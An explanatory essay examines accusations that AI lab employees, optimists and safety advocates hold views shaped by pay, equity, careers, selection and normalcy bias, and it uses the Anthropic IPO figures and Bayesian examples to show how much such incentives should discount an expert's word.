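# The charge that AI lab staff and AI optimists are biased by their incentives

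## Who accuses whom of bias, and what lab staff stand to gain

People on both sides of the debate over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) accuse the other side of incentive bias, meaning that they misjudge the danger, or their own part in it, because they gain from a particular answer. Safety advocates, who argue in public that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe and that its development should slow or stop, make this charge against the staff of AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also make it against optimists, who think the risk is small or easy to manage, whether or not those optimists work in the industry. The charge is partly a response to critics who have long told safety advocates that their fear has psychological causes, or that they gain from it.

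In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch, Andrew Ng asks why some people who know AI well warn of human extinction, in scenarios he considers closer to science fiction than science. Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, answers largely with a list of incentives. He says companies that train large models have pushed governments to put heavy rules on their competitors, including those that release open-source models. Some entrepreneurs use the danger to interest investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings are also an easy way to get attention, and they let a company or a legislator play the saviour. People who sell help with regulation benefit when there is more of it, and Ng thinks a prominent backer of SB-1047, a California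 AI safety bill of 2024, had such a conflict of interest.

Ng also describes how a sincere person might drift toward stronger claims about the dangers of AI. They make a mild statement, get attention or praise for it, and make a stronger one. After a few rounds, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias.

Several of the incentives Ng describes apply to the labs themselves. Ng suspects AI companies of exaggerating the danger because it makes their technology look impressive, while safety advocates suspect them of playing it down because they would otherwise have to stop building AI. A company could do both, by warning about AI ten years from now while reassuring people about the model it releases this week. So we can't tell which way a person's judgement will be biased just from their owning shares in a lab.

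Ng concedes that the motives behind a specific person's actions are "hard to guess" and says he prefers to argue about what a given policy would do, so his policy views do not rest on claims about motive. He therefore avoids the genetic fallacy, which is to treat a claim as false because of where it came from or why someone believes it. Someone who sells fire extinguishers may still be right that a building's wiring is dangerous. The same caution applies to safety advocates when they make the charge of bias against their accusers.

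### Two different targets

Ng is an example of the first kind of person whom safety advocates accuse. He grants that AI has problems and potentially harmful applications, but calls the extinction scenarios unrealistic. He also founded AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies, so he has a stake in the industry's growth without working at a lab. The charge against such an optimist is that his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is too low because a low number is more comfortable or more profitable.

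*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, founded the company in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Five years later, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective shareholders, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

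Amodei clearly recognizes the danger, but safety advocates allege that he and his staff have found excuses for taking part. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. Anthropic answers that it wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that a careful company can succeed commercially and other companies then have to compete on safety too.

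That answer includes the factual claim that a careful lab at the frontier makes the others more careful, which might be true. The second form of the bias charge is that Anthropic's people believe this claim because it lets them keep doing work that they enjoy and that makes them rich.

The two charges call for different evidence. If a survey found that lab staff put p(doom) at twice the public's figure, that would go a long way towards clearing them of underrating the risk, but it would make the complaint about taking part considerably worse. Evidence that other companies would build the same models anyway doesn't show how dangerous the models are, but it is nearly the whole defence for someone in Amodei's position. Some people are open to both charges. An engineer may take the long-run danger seriously and still underrate the danger of the next release, which will affect the share price.

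### Sinclair's salary

Safety advocates often make the charge by quoting the American novelist Upton Sinclair: "It is difficult to get a man to understand something ..." The sentence appears in *I, Candidate for Governor: And How I Got Licked* (1935), his account of his unsuccessful 1934 campaign for governor of California. Sinclair writes that he used to say it to his audiences, so it began as a campaign remark and wasn't based on a study.

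Sinclair's remark is still a fairly exact description of motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. The man he describes isn't lying, but has trouble understanding something that it suits him not to understand. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described one way this works. People ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. Both questions feel like honest inquiry to the person asking them.

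Sinclair's line suits the optimist better than it suits Amodei, who says he understands the danger and has described it in a prospectus. To apply the line to him, a critic has to name something else he fails to understand, presumably that Anthropic's existence makes matters worse. People who quote Sinclair against the labs do not always say what that is.

Normalcy bias is another explanation, and it does not depend on salary. It is the tendency to underrate a disaster that has not happened before and to expect life to go on as usual. A retired teacher who owns no shares can have it as strongly as an engineer.

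A selection effect is a pattern of belief in a group that comes from who joins and who stays, rather than from people changing their minds. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, the average level of worry there presumably fell a little, even though the remaining staff were as worried as before. Selection can also raise the level of worry. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, so a high level of concern among them may reflect what they believed when they joined more than what they learned at work.

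### How the labs pay

Lab staff earn large salaries, but the fortunes come from equity. In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers ("staff" is a senior grade) (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

Equity is a share in a company that an employee receives as pay. It vests, which means the employee comes to own it after working at the company long enough, and technology companies commonly spread this over four years. Someone who leaves early normally forfeits whatever has not vested, so unvested shares give employees a reason to stay. Anyone with unsold shares, vested or not, also has a reason to want the company's value to rise, including people who have resigned but kept their shares.

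A private company's shares have no open market, so an employee with shares worth a million dollars can still lack the cash to buy a house. Employees may also owe tax on their shares before they can sell any. Labs have dealt with this by arranging sales in which investors or the company buy shares from staff at a set price. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by the technology news site The Information that such sales at OpenAI and Anthropic had brought in about US$14 billion over five years.

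The estimate covers both early employees and investors, although Wilson's headline attributes the whole sum to staff. The figure for OpenAI is firmer. It held at least eight share sales in five years, and its employees received more than $9 billion. That leaves less than $5 billion of the estimate for Anthropic's staff and for investors in either company. Anthropic started later, with its first buyback in May 2025 and another sale early in 2026.

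Investors' valuation of Anthropic rose from $58 billion before the first buyback to $350 billion before the second sale, and Wilson reports that it had reached $900 billion by June 2026. Employees who sold at the first opportunity did well but missed most of the rise, and their colleagues almost certainly noticed.

A stock market listing lets staff sell their shares on any trading day, subject to some restrictions. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted draft listing papers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. It first sold shares to the public in November, in an initial public offering (IPO) priced at $83 a share. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19 and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company raised $81.3 billion, a record, ahead of the $75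 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

Reports disagree about the company's value on that first day. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion, while Nolan gives $1.76 trillion. The lower figure matches the share count. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) cites the prospectus's total of about 13.4 billion shares, which at $97 each are worth $1.3 trillion. The higher figure would require about 18 billion shares, so it may include options and other claims on shares not yet issued.

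MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed below $83 as recently as November 25, then rose for six sessions in a row to $121.04 on December 3, which valued the company at $1.58 trillion, just behind Meta. A hypothetical employee with 100,000 shares would have seen their value rise from under $8.3 million to $12.1 million in eight days, a gain equal to more than nine years of the top base salary in Anthropic's advertisement.

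When a company lists, existing shareholders usually agree not to sell their shares for a set period, called a lock-up. But Anthropic let current and former employees and consultants, and officers and directors other than the founders, sell up to 315 million shares in total on the first trading day. At that day's closing price, those shares were worth about $30 billion, twice what employees and investors at both labs had taken out in the previous five years. Outsiders don't yet know how many were sold.

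The remaining locked shares, held by investors as well as staff, unlock in stages. MarketWatch lists up to 303 million shares on December 15, three more batches by early February, 1.7 billion after the company reports its 2026 results, and more over the following year. Many of the people who decide how fast to build the next models and how carefully to test them will do so while holding shares they cannot yet sell.

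The value of those shares also depends on continued AI development. Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and lost $104 billion in the first nine months, much of it through a one-off charge, according to Stan. Investors who value it at $1.58 trillion are paying for what they expect it to make and sell later, and a long pause for safety would undermine that expectation.

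Staff at the other labs have different financial incentives. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, so its employees still depend on company-run share sales and have their largest payday ahead of them. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been publicly traded since 2004 and whose share price also reflects advertising, video and other businesses, so a DeepMind researcher with Alphabet stock has less money at stake in any single AI model than an Anthropic researcher does.

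Anthropic's management evidently sees the money as a possible problem. Amodei, whose fortune Forbes put at $15.5 billion before the listing, has reportedly worried that such large rewards might leave the company without people who care about its mission. Fore, citing the news site Axios, writes that Anthropic now asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result.

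The question is an attempt to create a selection effect by hiring people who could bear to lose the money. It looks like a weak filter. Candidates can guess which answer the interviewer hopes for, some of them spend more than $4,000 on coaching to get through the hiring process, and they give up nothing in the interview by giving the right answer. Interviewers also ask it before candidates own any shares, when they have almost no equity to lose. At least one candidate wrote on the anonymous workplace site Blind that they had told the interviewer no, they would not be happy about it.

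## The safety advocates' case: pay, careers, selection and normalcy bias

### Pay

Safety advocates disagree among themselves about how much the money explains. In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, several people argued on Twitter about groups that knew the risks of advanced AI and were building it anyway. Michael Page thought the builders did not really know the risks, because nobody had set out the case clearly enough. Oliver Habryka, who runs a web forum where much of the debate over AI risk takes place, was sceptical and wrote that it is very hard to convince people that their job does more harm than good. He quoted Sinclair's line about salary and understanding, and thought better arguments alone would rarely be enough.

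Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, agreed that the case for the risks was already clear. But he called salary "only a small part of the story". If pay were the main obstacle, he argued, researchers would seriously discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and balk only when the conclusion threatened their jobs. He thought most of them stopped long before that. Many also had other good jobs open to them.

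He blamed embarrassment instead. Researchers who became worried rarely told their colleagues, because AGI sounded like science fiction and colleagues might take the worry as an attack on their field. Someone who had worked in a large technology company's AI lab replied that raising the subject there, even over lunch, was a faux pas.

Bensinger's explanation fits 2022 better than 2026. The labs are still building even though the subject is now respectable, and fear of sounding strange can hardly restrain a company that uses the words "existential risks" in its prospectus.

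Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, a company that works on making AI controllable, puts more weight on incentives but does not think they come down to money. In a June 2023 Clearer Thinking interview, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, he said that people in tech who doubt the danger are "incentivized not to believe this". He also said that many engineers at the top labs would readily tell a journalist that AGI was close and might kill everyone. By his account, some of the people with the most direct financial interest acknowledged the danger.

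In *The Compendium*, a long argument about extinction risk published in late 2024, Leahy, Alfour and three co-writers say that "ideologically motivated individuals" drive the race to AGI, with the backing of the big technology companies. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, Leahy sorted the racers into five overlapping groups. Utopists, he said, believe they can bring about a wonderful future if they build AGI first, and he counts Anthropic and many people at OpenAI among them. He said that big technology companies want power, accelerationists think new technology is always good, and a few zealots would welcome AI replacing humanity. The fifth group, opportunists, join for the money, as they did with blockchain.

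Sinclair's line fits the opportunists much better than the utopists, who might do the work without pay. Leahy considers the utopists the biggest problem, because a good enough future seems to justify almost anything.

Leahy also compares the labs to tobacco companies, which called for more research to delay regulation. He is accusing them of deceit, which requires different evidence from an accusation of bias. As an example, he says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, let a senator at a Senate hearing treat Altman's 2015 warning about humanity's survival as a remark about jobs. Leahy says he can speak freely because he doesn't depend on anyone for money. But his company, Conjecture, would presumably gain if governments and customers demanded more controllable AI.

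Some lab employees have complained about their companies' incentives too. On June 4, 2024, Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported on an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". TIME counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind among its thirteen signatories. Six signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that special forms of corporate governance would not be enough to change this. The companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't, and the signatories did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily.

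Their first demand was that companies stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and stop punishing critics by interfering with "any vested economic benefit". For lab staff, that would include equity they have already earned. The letter describes how the threat of losing equity could keep employees quiet even when they see the danger, and does not accuse them of misjudging it. Outsiders therefore can't infer from the silence of lab staff that they feel safe.

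William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, made the same complaint to a Senate subcommittee that September (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He said that OpenAI had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of rigorous testing, and that the whole industry had incentives to hurry.

### Careers and identity

People can also become attached to their work for reasons that have little to do with pay. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, describes his own attachment in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter published on October 8, 2026, to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do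 harm, which he calls "the trap of motivated reasoning". He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that someone else would find a fix in time, but he could no longer keep this up when ChatGPT came out.

Bengio spent those years mainly as a university professor, so he was not protecting a lab salary. His confession is valuable because people seldom notice their own motivated reasoning, let alone publish it. But he has since changed his mind, and people who do so may naturally attribute their old view to bias and their new one to evidence. The letter also contains a more ordinary explanation, that he and many others in the field had underestimated how far the technology had come.

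The confession is about underrating the risk, but many of the people Bengio addresses don't underrate it. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September and describes an atmosphere of "almost resignation" there, with staff accepting that the race is happening and trying to make their own part as safe as they can. Bengio asks them to consider whether they want to take part in the race at all.

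He concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that lab staff have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to do good. So an employee's reason for staying can be both convenient and correct, and the letter doesn't explain how to tell when it is. Bengio replies that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

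Leahy applies the same standard to lab heads. In 2024 he said that one who sincerely wanted to stop the race would go to the president, the United Nations and every newspaper and beg for help. Altman and Amodei did speak to the UN Security Council in the autumn of 2026. Bengio, who also spoke there, writes that their speeches were very similar to his, but that they do not act like leaders who believe they have a choice.

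Bengio also has a new career to defend. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. He tells his readers that LawZero and groups like it lack time and "people like you", so the letter is partly a recruitment pitch. LawZero has no shareholders, but it benefits if lab researchers accept his argument.

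### Selection and culture

In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a longer list of explanations. *Making Sense of the Death Race* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) begins with a question they expect from readers, which is why anyone would build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if it would kill everyone, including its builders.

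The cynical explanation is self-interest. An OpenAI engineer may reason that if she resigns, OpenAI will go ahead without her, and that if OpenAI closes, Google will go ahead instead. Resigning would barely change the danger, while staying brings a large salary and perhaps a place on the winning team. If everyone reasons this way, they build the AI that kills them. This engineer sees the danger and chooses to take part, so she isn't biased. Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation is "somewhat overdoing things", though they grant that some people talk this way. Elon Musk, for example, said in June 2025 that AI was coming with or without him and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

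They also point out that inventors have often harmed themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. But Midgley had persuaded himself that lead was safe, whereas several AI lab leaders openly say that their technology could be dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that those leaders work in a field that has grown used to risk. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent, while stressing that this leaves a 75 to 90 percent chance that everything goes fine. Yudkowsky and Soares write that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's figure is at least 10,000 times as high, for a far worse failure. The comparison shows how much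 risk engineers normally accept, but it does not prove that Amodei has become numb to risk. Engineers can refuse to open a bridge, but people in his position say that if they stop building AI, someone else will build it.

Their anaesthesia example is better evidence that a profession can get used to avoidable harm. By the 1950s, between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 anaesthetics ended in death. The rate stayed there for more than two decades and was over one hundred times its later level. Researchers studied the problem extensively in those years, so ignorance does not explain the delay. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Hyman and Silver, who suggest that anaesthetists had grown accustomed to a rate that looked excellent beside the rest of medicine. In the 1980s the profession adopted simple monitoring standards and deaths fell sharply. Anaesthetists had no financial incentive to let patients die. But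 they could count deaths, while AI researchers have no comparable record of catastrophes to show whether their estimates are too low.

Safety advocates also think lab leaders are too optimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses engineers' letters about specific problems, and says there is perhaps a 20 percent chance of running into obstacles, a figure nobody would trust. They think lab leaders give similar numbers because they can't deny the risk but don't want to alarm anyone. Company founders are also unusually optimistic as a group, since people who expect to fail seldom start a company.

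Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some leaders don't quite believe what they say. Before OpenAI existed, Altman remarked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They think someone who really pictured the deaths of his friends and their children would not joke like that. They borrow the economist Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" for the absence of grief or horror. They offer this as a guess, and the evidence for it is weak, because people can talk calmly about dangers they believe in, as doctors do when they discuss fatal illnesses.

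The last explanation is selection. They write that people who took the danger seriously in 2015 did not found OpenAI, and that those who did start such companies had somehow convinced themselves it would be fine. They add that the now common defence, that China will build it if America doesn't, is not what people said when OpenAI began, which suggests the defence came after the decision.

OpenAI's founders did voice fears. Shortly before co-founding it, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that he did not feel the fear he expressed, but then no founder's warning could ever count against their theory. Anthropic also fits their theory poorly, since its founders left OpenAI over safety. A more defensible version of the theory is that labs select for a second belief, that one's own participation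 helps. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent can easily hold that belief.

Leahy says that if the head of an oil company told him climate change was not a big problem, he would learn nothing, because a person who thought otherwise would not have the job. As an invented example, suppose that 95 in 100 lab employees would call their work acceptable if it were, and that 90 in 100 would still say so if it weren't, because most of the dissenters had left. Hearing one employee call the work acceptable should raise the odds that it is acceptable by only about 6 percent (95 divided by 90). But if an employee calls it unacceptable, which 5 in 100 would do in the first case and 10 in 100 in the second, the odds should halve. So selection gives outsiders a reason to discount reassurance from lab staff and to listen closely when they are worried.

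### Normalcy bias and *Don't Look Up*

None of this explains why people with no connection to a lab remain calm. To explain that, safety advocates often turn to normalcy bias, and to the film *Don't Look Up* (2021), which was meant as a satire on climate change. Astronomers discover a comet on course for Earth. The president responds with denial, spin and distraction, and the media prefer celebrity gossip. A mission to deflect the comet is dropped for a scheme to mine it, and the comet hits and kills everyone.

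Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied it to AI in April 2023. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, asks readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He says people would surely rush to deflect it. Citing a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, he writes that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, yet the main responses were denial, mockery and resignation. One of his examples is Andrew Ng's 2016 quip that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

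A later survey found a similar figure. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10 percent or more. That wording includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so it is somewhat broader than Tegmark's asteroid comparison.

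Tegmark also quotes Sinclair, and notes that most AI researchers get money from big technology companies, directly or through nonprofits. But he thinks there are "more innocent explanations". People find it hard to forecast exponential change. They also find it hard to fear what they have never experienced, which is normalcy bias, though he doesn't use the term. And an immediate threat distracts them from a larger one behind it.

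Disaster researchers have long found that people who hear a flood or fire warning seldom panic. More often they first assume it is a false alarm, check what their neighbours are doing, and wait for someone else to confirm it. This makes the advocates' claim about normalcy bias plausible, but the research covers local dangers that arrive within minutes or days, so it doesn't show how well experts judge a new technology over several years.

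The habit is also often right, because many alarms are false. On Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg put it to Leahy that people are always predicting the end of the world and it hasn't ended. Leahy answered that anyone who reasons this way will be "right a lot until it actually matters", like a turkey that trusts the farmer until Thanksgiving. That is true, but it applies equally to a warning about anything. Leahy had just made a better point, that one has to look at the technology itself.

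Commentators on AI still invoke *Don't Look Up*. Founding Fuel's *Oppenheimer’s Lesson for the Age of AI* sets the film beside the story of the atomic bomb. In *I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI* (Shapira), a podcaster who fears rogue AI asks David Sirota, who co-wrote the film's story, whether AI is the real comet. The Dutch historian Bregman makes a related comparison with climate denial in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026). He says that climate denial was a problem of the political right twenty years ago and that "AI denial" is now a problem of the left. Most left-wing sceptics of AI don't hold lab equity, so pay is a poor explanation for their doubts.

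The comparison has an obvious weakness. A commenter on a discussion titled *I just watched Don't Look Up* objected that the film's threat differs enormously from real ones in "visibility, timescale, and certainty". Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and rivals with their own telescopes can check it. The estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 percent in February 2025, then fell close to zero within days as new observations made its orbit more certain. No instrument narrows estimates of the risk from AI in this way. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

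Experts also disagree. In *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to “Don’t Look Up”*, Harrison Dupré objected to Tegmark's essay on the grounds that many experts thought AGI was very far off or would never arrive. That disagreement has narrowed considerably. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together two researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who differ on whether an explosive acceleration in AI progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the probability at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Both think the world needs a serious plan either way, but further observation has not settled their disagreement as it settled the question about the asteroid 2024 YR4.

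Safety advocates reply that uncertainty is not reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that p(doom) figures are mostly intuition, but point out that intuition can err towards optimism as easily as towards pessimism. An engineer who can't calculate whether a bridge will stand has a reason to keep it closed. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that people with lower estimates are biased. In the film, the astronomers have done the calculations, so only a motive can explain why others refuse to believe them. Erdil and Kokotajlo have no such calculations and can disagree honestly, so anyone who attributes the lower estimate to wishful thinking needs evidence for that.

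Bensinger wrote in 2022 that people who build a dangerous machine should be quicker to investigate a serious warning about it, but should not need less evidence to believe it. By that standard, a lab researcher has failed if she has never examined the case for catastrophe, whatever her salary, but not if she has examined it carefully and still thinks the risk is small.

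## The answers of optimists and lab staff

### The charge cuts both ways

In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work, published a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One founder, Ege Erdil, is the researcher who disagrees with Kokotajlo about how soon AI will surpass every human expert. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the book offers parables instead of evidence. The founders expect companies to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong.

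The first person to comment on a forum copy of the essay called its arguments reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith, because the Mechanize founders' business depends on speeding AI up. A second commenter replied that the same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky and Soares. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donations would probably stop and both would lose their jobs. The commenter added that the Mechanize founders could use their technical skills in safety work, but doubted that MIRI's skills were much use anywhere else. The commenter did not believe that money had shaped anyone's views in this case, but argued that people can make the accusation against anyone they disagree with and seldom consider whether it applies to themselves.

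Others replied that the MIRI salaries are low for the AI industry. One of them wrote that a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks, starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in equity. The same person added that Barnett will probably be a billionaire if Mechanize succeeds.

But the strength of the incentive depends on how much someone would lose by changing their mind, and salary alone is a poor measure of that because it leaves out what else they could earn. Soares used to be a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could probably make more than $235,000 by going back, so money gives him little reason to keep warning people. Yudkowsky is a harder case because he has a larger salary and a more unusual career. He answered that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He also said he had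 changed MIRI's mission twice. The first time was in 2001, when he told his main funder, who was paying him to build advanced AI as fast as possible, that making it safe might be a problem.

Barnett also said in his own defense that he had argued against AI risk in public since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. He thinks friends and colleagues sway people's opinions far more than money does. That may be right, but many of an AI company founder's friends and colleagues probably work in AI.

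The sums on the industry's side are plainly larger. Safety advocates can't say that there are none on theirs.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, had made a harsher version of this argument in an essay on the firm's website in June 2023. He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and Bootleggers" from economists who study regulation. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it by selling liquor. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the Baptists in Andreessen's version spread a moral panic about AI and the bootleggers take advantage of it. He counted professional AI safety researchers among the bootleggers because they are "paid to be doomers". He expected the big companies to get the rules they wanted. He thinks the big banks did so in 2010, when Congress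 passed the Dodd-Frank Act to rein them in and they ended up larger.

The big companies did not behave like bootleggers when California tried to regulate them a year later. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) notes in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that Google, OpenAI and Meta all strongly opposed SB-1047. Andreessen could reply that a company may oppose one bill while hoping for another that suits it better, but in this case the supposed bootleggers were on the same side as the optimists.

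### When motive matters

Andreessen conceded in the same essay that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and that their arguments have to be considered on their merits. He is right about arguments. Barnett and colleagues, for example, say that evolution could shape human desires only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain. AI training adjusts every part of the network directly, so they expect its results to be easier to predict. A reader who knows some computer science can check whether that comparison holds. Rejecting it because of Mechanize's business plan would be the genetic fallacy, since Barnett's financial interest doesn't affect whether the comparison is sound.

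But most people who hear a lab researcher say that the risk is low have no evidence they can check. Often the researcher has given only a number, or has based the claim on tests of a model that the company hasn't released. These listeners are relying on the researcher's word, so they need to know how likely the researcher would be to say the same thing if it were false.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an expert's incentives can matter. A listener starts with even odds between low and high risk, then hears an expert say "low risk". By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds that the risk is low by the probability that the expert would say this if it were true, divided by the probability that the expert would say it if it were false. A disinterested expert says "low risk" with probability 0.9 when the risk is low and 0.1 when it is high. The ratio is nine to one, so the listener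 should now be 90 percent confident that the risk is low. An expert with shares in a lab also says "low risk" with probability 0.9 when the risk is low, but with probability 0.6 when it is high. That ratio is 1.5 to one, so she should be only 60 percent confident.

| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if risk is low | Chance of hearing it if risk is high | What she should then believe |
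|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert: "low risk" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% that risk is low |
| Interested expert: "low risk" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% that risk is low |
| Interested expert: "high risk" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% that risk is high |

Reassurance from an expert with a stake in the outcome is still some evidence, but much weaker evidence than a warning from the same person. Hearing the same reassurance from ten colleagues at the same lab would add little, since they hold the same shares and talk to each other.

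In this example, the disinterested expert's warning is stronger evidence than the interested expert's, although people often say that a statement against the speaker's own interest is the best evidence. The disinterested expert's warning would raise the listener's estimate to 90 percent. The interested expert's warning would raise it further only if lab staff almost never raised false alarms. If they did so 2 times in 100 instead of 10, her estimate would rise to 95 percent.

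Most of the discount comes from assuming that the interested expert gives false reassurance with probability 0.6. If that probability were 0.2, the expert's reassurance would bring the listener's confidence to 82 percent, nearly as high as a disinterested expert could bring it. So a critic who wants to dismiss what lab staff say needs some evidence of how much their position distorts it.

*Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), an essay by Scott Alexander, gives several reasons why accusations of bias rarely settle anything. Anyone can think of a bias for either side of a question. For example, supporters of colonising the moon may have watched too much science fiction, and opponents may dislike new technology. People also notice mainly the biases that hurt their own side. When researchers showed partisans a video about Israel and Palestine that was meant to be neutral, each side thought it favoured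 the other.

Alexander also points out that the person with the most at stake is often the best informed. A teacher arguing with a plumber about teachers' pay has more to gain but also knows more about teaching. Similarly, lab staff hold shares in their companies but have also seen the unreleased models. And someone who is told they may be biased can do little with the information. They reexamine their opinion, it still seems right, and the discussion makes no progress.

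Alexander allows for a few exceptions. He thinks it is fair to mention a bias if the listener would be surprised to learn of it, if someone has measured it, or if a less biased source is available. An Anthropic engineer knows she owns shares, but a television audience may not, so it is useful to tell them. Listeners can also turn to academics who take no company money. He thinks people do best when they look for bias in themselves, as Bengio eventually did.

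### Doom as advertising

Many critics agree with Ng that the labs gain by exaggerating the danger. If that is right, warnings from lab staff aren't against their interest. Suppose the interested expert in the example also gained from raising the alarm, and did so with probability 0.3 even when the risk was low. After hearing the warning, the listener should then put the probability that the risk is high at only 57 percent.

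The criticism returned in September 2026, after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) asks whether this was more hype to draw in investment, but leaves the question open. She mainly argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

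The science writer Philip Ball doesn't think the executives are necessarily lying. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published that October, says the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that its leaders now seem to believe it. On this view, a lab researcher's fear of AI is itself motivated reasoning, because it is flattering to think that one's work could end the world. Andreessen had said much the same about AI builders in 2023, quoting John von Neumann's remark about Oppenheimer that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin".

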